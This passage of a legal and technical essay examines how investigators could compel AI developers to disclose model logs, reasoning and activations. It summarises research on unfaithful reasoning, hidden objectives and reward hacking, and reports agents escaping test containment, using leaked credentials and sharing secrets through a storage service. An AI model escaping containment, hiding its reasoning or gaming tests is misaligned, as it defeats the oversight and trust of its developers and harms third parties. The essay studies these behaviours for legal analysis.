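The European test is whether material exists independently of the will. The drive in the storage unit existed whatever the engineer decided to say, so it would probably fall outside the privilege. The Canadian test is whether the police would really have found the drive without her. That is close to Downes's reasoning in *Shergill*, and it gives a compelled witness much better protection. But only she has the immunity, so the prosecution can still use both her testimony and the drive against her employer.

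American prosecutors can also make a reluctant witness testify by granting immunity against the use of both the testimony and any evidence derived from it, which the Supreme Court accepted as sufficient in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). This immunity can make it harder to prosecute the witness later. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A prosecutor who might want to charge an AI engineer would therefore have reason to think carefully before compelling her to explain the company's model.

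In the European Union, individuals under investigation by a regulator have more protection than companies. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man identified as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state cannot punish a person for refusing to give answers that might establish their guilt of a crime, or of an offence with penalties severe enough to count as criminal. The court refused to limit individuals to the narrower protection that companies have. It also held that the right to silence does not excuse a person from attending a hearing.

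Portolano Cavallo's *The European Court of Justice recognizes the right to silence of individuals* points out that employees, whose right to silence is broader than a company's, might use it in ways that benefit their employer, since a company can speak only through its staff. The difference can also create a conflict. An engineer may want to say nothing while the developer wants her to cooperate, or the developer may want to blame her, so she would be wise to have her own lawyer.

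### Lawsuits and contempt

The company whose server the agent entered may also sue. Civil courts routinely make parties answer questions and hand over documents, and a Canadian party generally has to answer even when the answers suggest a crime. In *Juman v. Doucette* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the other side cannot simply pass those answers to the police, although the police can obtain them with a warrant. If prosecutors then bring charges, the witness has to rely on the immunities.

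A lawsuit can start to resemble a prosecution when one party accuses another of contempt, meaning deliberate disobedience of a court order. In *Sutherland Estate v. Murphy* (2025), the Court of Appeal for Ontario considered the case of Colin Murphy, whom the plaintiffs accused of running a cryptocurrency fraud. They had a court order that let them seize his phones, but he took back his iPhone and deleted its data. While he was accused of contempt, a judge ordered him to answer the plaintiffs' questions, which he did in five sessions. The judge then used his answers to find that he could still produce the data, and sentenced him to five months in jail.

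The appeal judges held that this violated section 11(c). Contempt can lead to imprisonment, so a person accused of it counts as charged with an offence even in a private lawsuit. The plaintiffs argued that the section did not apply because their main aim was to make Murphy comply, although they had also asked the judge to punish him. The appeal judges replied that the two aims are hard to separate, and that punishment was all that remained if he did not comply. They also found no adequate proof that the data still existed, and a person does not disobey an order by failing to produce data that no longer exists. A plaintiff who accused an engineer of withholding activations would face the same problem unless somebody could prove that the company had saved them.

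*Sutherland Estate* involved no parallel criminal prosecution, and it did not change ordinary civil questioning. The ruling protects only against compelled speech, so a person accused of contempt may still have to hand over existing documents. Section 11(c) also does not cover answers given before the accusation, which gives plaintiffs a reason to question someone first and allege contempt later. The company gains nothing from the ruling because, under *Amway*, it cannot be a witness.

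### The engineer who is asked what the model registered

Suppose an engineer at the developer ran an interpretation tool on the saved activations the morning after the break-in. Investigators want her to say whether the model represented the server as real, and whether the company knew.

If police in Ontario invite an AI company's employee to an interview, she can decline. If they arrest her because she set the AI agent's internet permissions, she has the same right to silence that protected Shergill. If prosecutors charge only the company and call her as a witness, she must normally answer, and her answers can help convict the company. An EU regulator could require her to appear, but could not punish her for withholding answers that might establish her own guilt of a criminal offence. Where she is required to answer, in Ontario or the EU, she cannot refuse only because the truth would hurt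 her employer.

The regulator could also question the developer. Under *Orkem*, it could ask what text the tool had produced and who had received it, but it could not ask the developer to confirm that it had released the agent despite knowing the danger. It is less clear whether the regulator could ask what the model registered. The company does not necessarily know what a model's activations carry, so an answer need not admit anything. But the answer would be an assessment rather than a plain fact, and under *Mannesmann* a company need not give an assessment that would concede an infringement. The most defensible rule would require the developer to report the tool's output, but not to agree that the output amounted to a warning.

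The police cannot test an engineer's reading of a model's activations by typing it into a device, as they can with a passcode, and this favours letting her stay silent. If she fears prosecution, she has an obvious motive to blame the model or her managers. Pressuring her to explain could therefore produce the unreliable evidence that Belgium's Court of Cassation thought the privilege against self-incrimination should exclude.

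The developer's position is much worse if she wrote down her conclusions that morning. Her memo would then be an existing document, and Canadian, EU and American rules would all require the company to produce it unless another protection applied, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. Meyer notes that in the EU this confidentiality does not cover material a company gathers in an ordinary internal investigation, so it probably would not protect a memo from one. A developer may therefore create the best evidence against itself by examining its model promptly, and would have no such memo to produce if it never looked.

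## What an order to reveal a model's hidden states would require

An engineer can say what a model registered only after somebody has kept a record, run the model on it and decided what the resulting numbers mean. The police may need different help with each step. The material they could ask for falls into three groups:

- Stored material is already on file. It includes the weights, the logs of what the agent did, any saved written reasoning and the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a company gives its model.
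- Generated material exists only when somebody runs the model. Unsaved activations belong here.
- Interpreted material is a claim about what activations mean, such as "the model registered that the server was real".

### The records on file

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what investigators need to explain an agent's failure. The most important item is a complete activity log, which records the prompts, the web pages and other outside information the model received, its written reasoning and its actions. An agent often combines several models with ordinary software that passes text between them, so each part needs its own log. To reconstruct the incident, investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the random seed, a number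 that determines the outcome of the random choices.

Much of this may disappear quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default unless the law required it. If the police take two months to work out which company ran the agent, the log may already have been deleted, and a production order can't recover it. An early demand to preserve the evidence, like the one the state attorneys general sent OpenAI, may therefore matter more than any later order.

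Written reasoning is the easiest part of the log to use, because anyone can read it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper on testing agents, points out that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it takes any outside action. A sentence such as "this server belongs to a real company, but I will continue" would be very useful to a prosecutor. Its usefulness depends on whether the reasoning accurately reflects what produced the model's behaviour, a property researchers call faithfulness.

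### How far to trust written reasoning

In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that an expert favours answer C, and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

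In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, the rate at which a model mentioned a hint that had changed its answer ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method and family predicted this rate better than its size did. A court therefore could not apply one model's rate to another.

A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Police who obtain only the visible chat could therefore miss most of what the model wrote about its reasons. But these percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The study also tested hints in exam questions, which are very different from a break-in.

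Reasoning can also mislead a reader even when it includes the deciding factor. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that had to stay faithful to a source document but did not. In 65.1% of its reasoning on one group of documents, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. Someone who saw only Claude's reasoning would probably find it responsible, and would need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced its task with another. An order for written reasoning should therefore cover the prompts too.

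Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while shortcut-related language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

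Investigators who rely on a model's written reasoning have good reason to ask how the developer trained the model. If training penalised it for writing about misconduct, reasoning that doesn't mention any is weak evidence that none occurred.

Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is reportedly "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the written reasoning interpretable. If models do more of their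 reasoning outside the text, the police will have a stronger reason to ask for activations.

### Recreating the activations

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of layers, and after each layer the model has a list of numbers for that token. The length of the list is the model's width. An illustrative model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, might use two bytes for each number. Saving one list per layer would then take:

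80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

The hidden states for 10,000 tokens total about 13 GB, while the text would take up perhaps 40 kilobytes. An agent that worked through a million tokens would produce about 1.3 terabytes of hidden states, more than nine times the size of the model's weights (70 billion numbers, or about 140 GB). Saving everything would take more space, because the model also computes other numbers inside each layer.

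An order could be limited to one layer's activations from one suspicious session. These take up about 16 kilobytes per token, or 164 MB for the 10,000 tokens, which would fit on any phone. A developer may be right that routinely saving every layer for every customer is impossibly expensive, but that objection may not hold for an order this narrow.

If the activations weren't saved, someone has to recompute them, either by replaying the saved text or by rerunning the task. In a replay, an engineer feeds the saved text through the same weights and records the activations, so the model doesn't choose any words. In a rerun, the model starts again from the original task and may do something different. The victim's server may also have changed since the incident, and letting the agent contact it again could lead to a second break-in.

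A rerun may differ partly because models often choose at random among several likely words. Engineers can prevent this by always taking the most likely one, but reruns can still differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. Computers that run AI models round much more finely, but the order of addition can still change the result.

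Companies usually process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch can affect the order of the arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two possible tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different word, and the texts can diverge further. In one test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same prompt in five batch settings, always taking the likeliest token. Four of the outputs matched, but the output from a batch of eight identical prompts differed from the others starting at the 58th token. This single example shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

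Reproducing a run also depends on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results were almost perfectly reproducible with four bytes per number, but quite unstable with BF16, a common two-byte format. So a police laboratory with the right weights and prompt could still get a different run from the developer's. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specially written software that makes runs identical to the last bit. It would help investigators most if the company had been using it when the incident happened.

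Replaying the record avoids most of this trouble. Rounding may still shift the activations slightly, but it can't change the text. The replay needs every token the model saw, in order, including the hidden reasoning and whatever the server sent back. It also needs the exact version of the model, which the developer may have replaced since. An order for "the activations" therefore requires a complete log, the old weights and somebody to run the model on the log. If any part of the log is missing, the best anyone can offer is a rerun, which is evidence of what the model tends to do rather than of what happened.

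### From numbers to a claim

The simplest tool for interpreting activations is a linear probe, a formula that turns one list of activations into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of 8,192 activations for one token at one layer, and w is a list of 8,192 weights that belong to the probe, not the model. To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its matching weight and add up the results. Adding the number b shifts this total up or down. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then converts the total to p, a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a p of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

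A specialist finds w and b by training the probe on labelled examples. To test whether a model registered that a server was real, she might collect activations from sessions on real servers, labelled 1, and from simulated exercises, labelled 0. A computer would adjust w and b until the scores match the labels. She could then apply the probe to activations from the night of the break-in.

Choosing the training examples takes judgement. If all the simulated exercises used invented company names, the probe might learn to recognise familiar names and give the victim's server a high score because the victim is well known. The developer's specialist could train another probe on exercises that used real names and get a low score. Both probes might do well on their own test examples and still give conflicting scores for the session at issue.

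A probe can also easily look more accurate than it is. With 8,192 weights and b to adjust, it can usually fit any set of labels on up to 8,193 examples, even labels assigned by coin toss. Specialists therefore have to test it on examples they did not use to fit it. They also have to choose a layer and decide how high a score counts as a yes.

Even with a good probe, a p of 0.88 means only that the activations resemble those from real servers in the training set, not that there was an 88% chance that the model "knew". The information may also have been present without affecting what the model did. To test that, researchers can change the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the model acts differently, but this is a separate experiment that requires more access to the model.

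Other tools produce words instead of a score. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that a person can label, such as "AI regulation". The logit lens shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. An activation oracle is a second model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, like the tool Anthropic used on the Mythos 5 incident. The output of these tools is easier to read than a probe's score, which may make it look more certain than it is.

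### How well extraction works in tests

Researchers test these tools by hiding something in a model and seeing whether an investigator can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal that objective. They gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This is good evidence that access helps, but four teams are too few to show how much of the help came from the weights and how much from the training data.

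*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared techniques for uncovering information that a model conceals. The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third answered questions as though the user were of a particular gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess each secret.

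The most effective techniques drew out the hidden information without looking inside the model. In one, called prefilling, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. In a similar technique, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but worked less well for the secret word. Tools that read the activations did better than simple guessing but were less effective.

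Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret shows up in the activations only in some runs. If an investigator's tool finds no sign that a model registered a real server, the information may still have been available to the model. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training had made some activations unrealistically easy to read, and the tools looked much better until the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations.

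The larger study in *AuditBench* covers 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. The behaviours included flattery and a subtle loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text.

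Tools that used the models' activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to examine, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models trained more thoroughly not to confess. In some cases they made a large difference. For one model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Prefilling with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16.

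One tool, which altered the activations to push the model towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models under this treatment often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. This resembles a false confession under pressure, and a court should be very wary of a statement obtained by altering a model's activations.

These results may not carry over well to a real investigation. The researchers planted the behaviours with narrow training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether tools that help with such models also help with behaviours that arise naturally. The investigators in *AuditBench* also had ten guesses, while a prosecutor has to defend one claim. The studies looked for lasting traits or secrets, whereas the police want to know what a model registered at a particular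 moment.

The most successful techniques require permission to run the model in unusual ways, which ordinary customers may not have, but a judge would not need to order the developer to hand over its weights. A developer worried about theft could let investigators run these tests on its own premises. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access of this kind. But prefilling is a weak way to answer a question about one past session, because it makes the model produce a new statement that investigators cannot independently verify.

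### Sorting the material under Belgian and European law

Belgium's article 88quater and the European test were written for computers and people, so applying them to a model takes some guesswork. The table gives the most plausible result for each kind of material.

| Material | Information duty | Cooperation duty | Independent of the will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logs and saved written reasoning | Passwords, and where the files are | Copying the files | Probably yes |
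| Activations from replaying a saved record | How to run the model | Running it, arguably | Probably yes |
| Activations from a fresh rerun | How to run the model | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A claim about what activations mean | How the tool works | Doubtful | No, unless somebody has already written it down |

Investigators can use the information duty to get help reaching the weights, but not to make an engineer send them. The cooperation duty covers operating a system, which, read literally, includes running a model. The developer could object that the rest of the provision is about finding and copying relevant data, while a run creates new data. A replay fits the provision better than a rerun because it recovers something about a past event. Training a new probe is even further from what the article describes, and the developer could also raise Apple's objections to building new tools.

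A prosecutor might try to get an interpretation under the information duty instead, since it covers how to reach data "in an understandable form". That phrase suits encrypted messages, which were readable before somebody encrypted them, but activations never had a readable form. The duty could reasonably require an engineer to explain which layer a tool reads and what examples its makers trained it on. An independent expert should decide whether the tool's output means that the model registered a real server.

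If the developer or the engineer is a suspect, the duty to cooperate does not apply, but this exemption may offer little protection. Investigators who use a compelled password to copy the weights and the log can replay the session themselves. The exemption then matters only if the state lacks the computers or the skill to run the model. This raises an objection similar to the one made to *Minteh*, that a suspect's protection should not shrink as the state's tools improve.

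Under the European test, a human developer would have little hope of protecting the saved files themselves, because they exist regardless of what she decides. Whether a company could invoke the test is unsettled. Unsaved activations are harder to classify. The best comparison is a blood sample, whose alcohol level is unknown until a laboratory measures it but doesn't depend on the driver's will. A replay is similar because the weights and the log largely determine its output. A fresh rerun can produce a different result each time, so it is hard to describe that result as something that already existed.

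Two honest engineers can interpret the same activations differently, and investigators can't test either interpretation the way they can test a passcode. They can check whether they have the right weights by replaying the log and seeing if the model gives high probability to the words it originally wrote, but this doesn't show whether an interpretation is correct. The researchers in the tests above could mark an answer right or wrong only because they had planted the secret themselves.

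The biggest difference from the password cases is that the state usually does not hold the model's weights, whereas the police already had Minteh's phones. For a commercial model, the equivalent of the phone is a set of files on servers the developer owns or rents, perhaps in another country. An order to hand over those files looks more like the demands for documents in *Funke* and *J.B.* than like a demand for a passcode.

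That gives a developer a better argument than Minteh had, though it might still fail. In *Funke*, customs officers only believed that the documents existed. A company selling access to a model clearly has its weights, so an order for them would not be a fishing expedition. An order for "any activations showing awareness of a real server" would be much closer to one, since the developer would have to search for evidence against itself and decide which activations count.

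If the developer has published the weights, the police can download the model themselves and need only the session's log and settings, which the operator is more likely to have. They could then replay the break-in and hire their own expert to read the activations, without compelling the developer to do anything.

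## Existing powers to make AI developers disclose

The European Commission has a more direct power to examine models than Belgian police, who would have to interpret article 88quater broadly to make a developer run its model for them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It can demand access to a model's internals without suspecting anyone of a crime, wherever the developer is based, as long as the developer offers the model in the EU.

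American authorities mostly use older investigative powers, though some states now require developers to report on their models. The victim of a break-in can also sue and ask the court to order the disclosure of evidence.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice". If these discussions don't settle the matter, the Commission can make formal demands.

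*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers must already keep, and "any additional information" it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, but no judge has to approve it. Unlike a Canadian production order, it can also include questions that the company must answer.

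*Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", such as humans losing control of a model. The Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, "including source code".

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Evaluators can get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

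The regulation does not mention activations, but they are clearly part of a running model's state. In the invented case, the Commission's experts could replay the saved session on the developer's model and read the activations. They could probably also use any interpretation tool that the developer's researchers use. The regulation is less clear about whether the developer would have to build a tool it lacked. It forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, but not having built a tool is hardly such a constraint.

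The Commission can examine a model only to check compliance or study a systemic risk, and the access must suit that purpose. It could not use article 92 simply to help the police convict a customer. It would also need the session's log, which it would have to request separately and which the developer might no longer have.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about 6,800 times the fine Yahoo received in Belgium. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, points out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. A developer that withheld evidence could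 therefore be fined even if its model were shown to be safe.

### Whether a developer can refuse to admit a breach

None of these articles mentions self-incrimination, and neither does the implementing regulation. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights found in the EU's general rules on product inspections. Under those rules, authorities must give reasons for their decisions, explain how to appeal and normally hear the company before acting. The implementing regulation also gives a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before it is fined. Developers can use these rights to dispute what the evidence means, but not to refuse to hand it over.

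The preamble to the EU's main competition regulation, from 2003, explicitly confirms that the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement. The AI Act has no such statement, but this probably matters less than it seems to, because the competition rules that applied in *Orkem* had none either. The Court of Justice instead derived the protection from companies' general right to defend themselves. A developer would have a good case for the same protection, since under both laws the Commission investigates a company and then decides whether to fine it.

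But *Orkem* only protects a company from having to give certain answers. A developer could invoke it if the Commission asked it to concede that it had ignored a danger. The most intrusive demand, letting the Commission's experts read the activations themselves, gets the least protection because the developer does not have to answer anything.

The Commission is also not bound by a rule like the one that makes Canadian tax auditors stop using their powers once their main purpose is to establish criminal liability. It can use its powers before it opens proceedings for a fine, then rely on what it found to prove the infringement. This is easier to defend when the result is a regulatory fine rather than a criminal conviction. The implementing regulation leaves open what would happen if a national prosecutor later wanted the same material for a case against the developer or one of its engineers.

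### The break-ins behind the inquiries

The Commission's first major test of these powers concerns models that escaped from their developers' own evaluations. In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of one and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the AI Act requires.

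The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation that its agents were trying to cheat on a difficult cybersecurity test by finding the solutions elsewhere. The agents got around their containment measures, reached the internet and logged in to Hugging Face with publicly visible usernames and passwords.

Agents had also left notes in an outside storage service, where agents working on other tasks found them. They came to use the service as a message board to share discoveries and login details. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen agents communicating and using the internet without permission. It had also run the test without the safeguards it uses for its public products.

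Outsiders could hardly have discovered those early warnings without OpenAI's records. Such records are also the evidence most likely to show whether the company was careless, so a regulator has more reason to demand them than the model's activations.

Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins after OpenAI had done so. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed the test allowed it to use. MLex (2026) reports that another incident involving OpenAI's models affected a German website.

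By early September the European Commission had sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about security, independent testing and how they monitor their models after release. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On October 9 the Commission convened its panel of independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

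Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The developers have a serious argument that the AI Act does not apply to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and KC and colleagues note that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had not been released. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) also quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

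Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent was put into service because it escaped during development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a different view, which a Commission official gave to Euronews. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

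The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants it. A developer places a model on the market under the Act by supplying it for distribution or use as part of its business. OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

The Commission has also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it will assess each incident separately. This argument is more plausible when employees use an unreleased model to run or improve a product that customers pay for than when the model is only being tested. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objects that deciding case by case gives companies too little legal certainty.

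The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion appears to be meant for planned trials, so it may not apply to a model attacking a real server during tests that Anthropic meant to be simulations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that the exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world. He is right that such a gap would be dangerous, but this may be a reason to amend the Act rather than to read it more broadly.

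If the developer later releases the model, the Commission's position is much stronger, and it could ask what happened during testing. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and the preamble confirms that an earlier research phase does not excuse a developer once the model is on sale.

Refusing to answer would be risky even if the model was never released. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, and their test failures may show how well they manage risks in general. The Commission may also need facts to decide whether the exemption applies. A developer that stays silent because it considers itself exempt could be fined if the courts disagree.

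### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in autumn 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

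A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that the FTC issues without a judge's approval. It can require documents, written answers or testimony. A company that receives one can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and the company risks punishment for contempt if it disobeys the court.

The FTC protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, so it would probably compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. Internal test reports and emails would help with this more than activations. The FTC could probably demand saved activations if they were relevant, but its powers include nothing like the EU's list of ways to access a running model's internals.

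Anthropic and OpenAI have no Fifth Amendment privilege because they are companies. If an executive invokes the privilege and refuses to testify, the FTC could seek the US attorney general's approval to grant immunity and compel the testimony.

A company also can't avoid answering by choosing a spokesperson who intends to stay silent. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), federal officials sent written questions to a company in a civil case while considering criminal charges. The Supreme Court held that the company had to appoint someone who could answer without self-incrimination. It also allowed prosecutors to use the answers against an officer who gave them without invoking his privilege against self-incrimination. The Court left room to object if the government brings a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution. An AI company might struggle to find a suitable spokesperson if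 the only engineer who understands what a model did risks self-incrimination by answering.

### State laws and the federal draft

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

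SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also reportable, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that stole data without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions.

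New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

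These laws mainly require developers to write reports and do not let officials look inside a model. A false report can bring a penalty, but outsiders may find it hard to detect one without seeing the underlying records. Independent audits could help, depending on what the auditors get to see.

The federal SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

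The privilege against self-incrimination is unlikely to block any of these reporting duties, since they fall on companies. Even individuals often have to make routine reports that could expose them to prosecution. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their name and address.

### Getting evidence in a lawsuit

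In an American lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to demand relevant documents and testimony from the other, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case. The company whose server the agent entered could sue and ask for the developer's test reports, its logs and perhaps access to the model. An engineer could still invoke the Fifth Amendment, but a civil jury, unlike a criminal one, may be allowed to draw an unfavourable conclusion from the engineer's silence.

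Cen and colleagues found that claimants often get stuck before they reach that stage. A court may want them to show why they need to see inside a system, but they can't show this without having seen inside it. The researchers call the result the "privatization of proof". They identify seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack:

- the model itself, including its weights and activations
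- the data used to train and test it
- documents that explain how the company designed it
- logs of how it behaved in use
- technical expertise
- computing power
- the software tools needed to study it

Courts tend to argue about the model and the data, but Cen and colleagues think the last three matter just as much. A victim who obtained a model's weights would still need powerful chips to run them and a specialist to interpret the activations.

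Two cases about TrueAllele, a DNA program, show how a claimant can get past the first obstacle. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court refused to give a defendant the program's source code. It reasoned that patents and published articles already explained the method, and that existing studies and expert testimony were enough to assess its reliability. Cen and colleagues object that different programs can implement the same method, and that some may contain errors that a description of the method would not reveal.

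A New Jersey appeal court reached the opposite result in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The defence pointed to FST, another DNA program based on the same method, whose code had become available through a court order in an earlier case. An audit had found that FST left out some of the less informative DNA data, an undocumented step that could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The judges also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies that supposedly proved its reliability.

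Pickett benefited because someone else had already examined a similar program. A claimant suing an AI developer could similarly cite Anthropic's published findings on Mythos 5, whose activations sometimes indicated that an environment was real when its written reasoning described it as a simulation. These findings are a good reason to doubt that written reasoning alone will settle the question.

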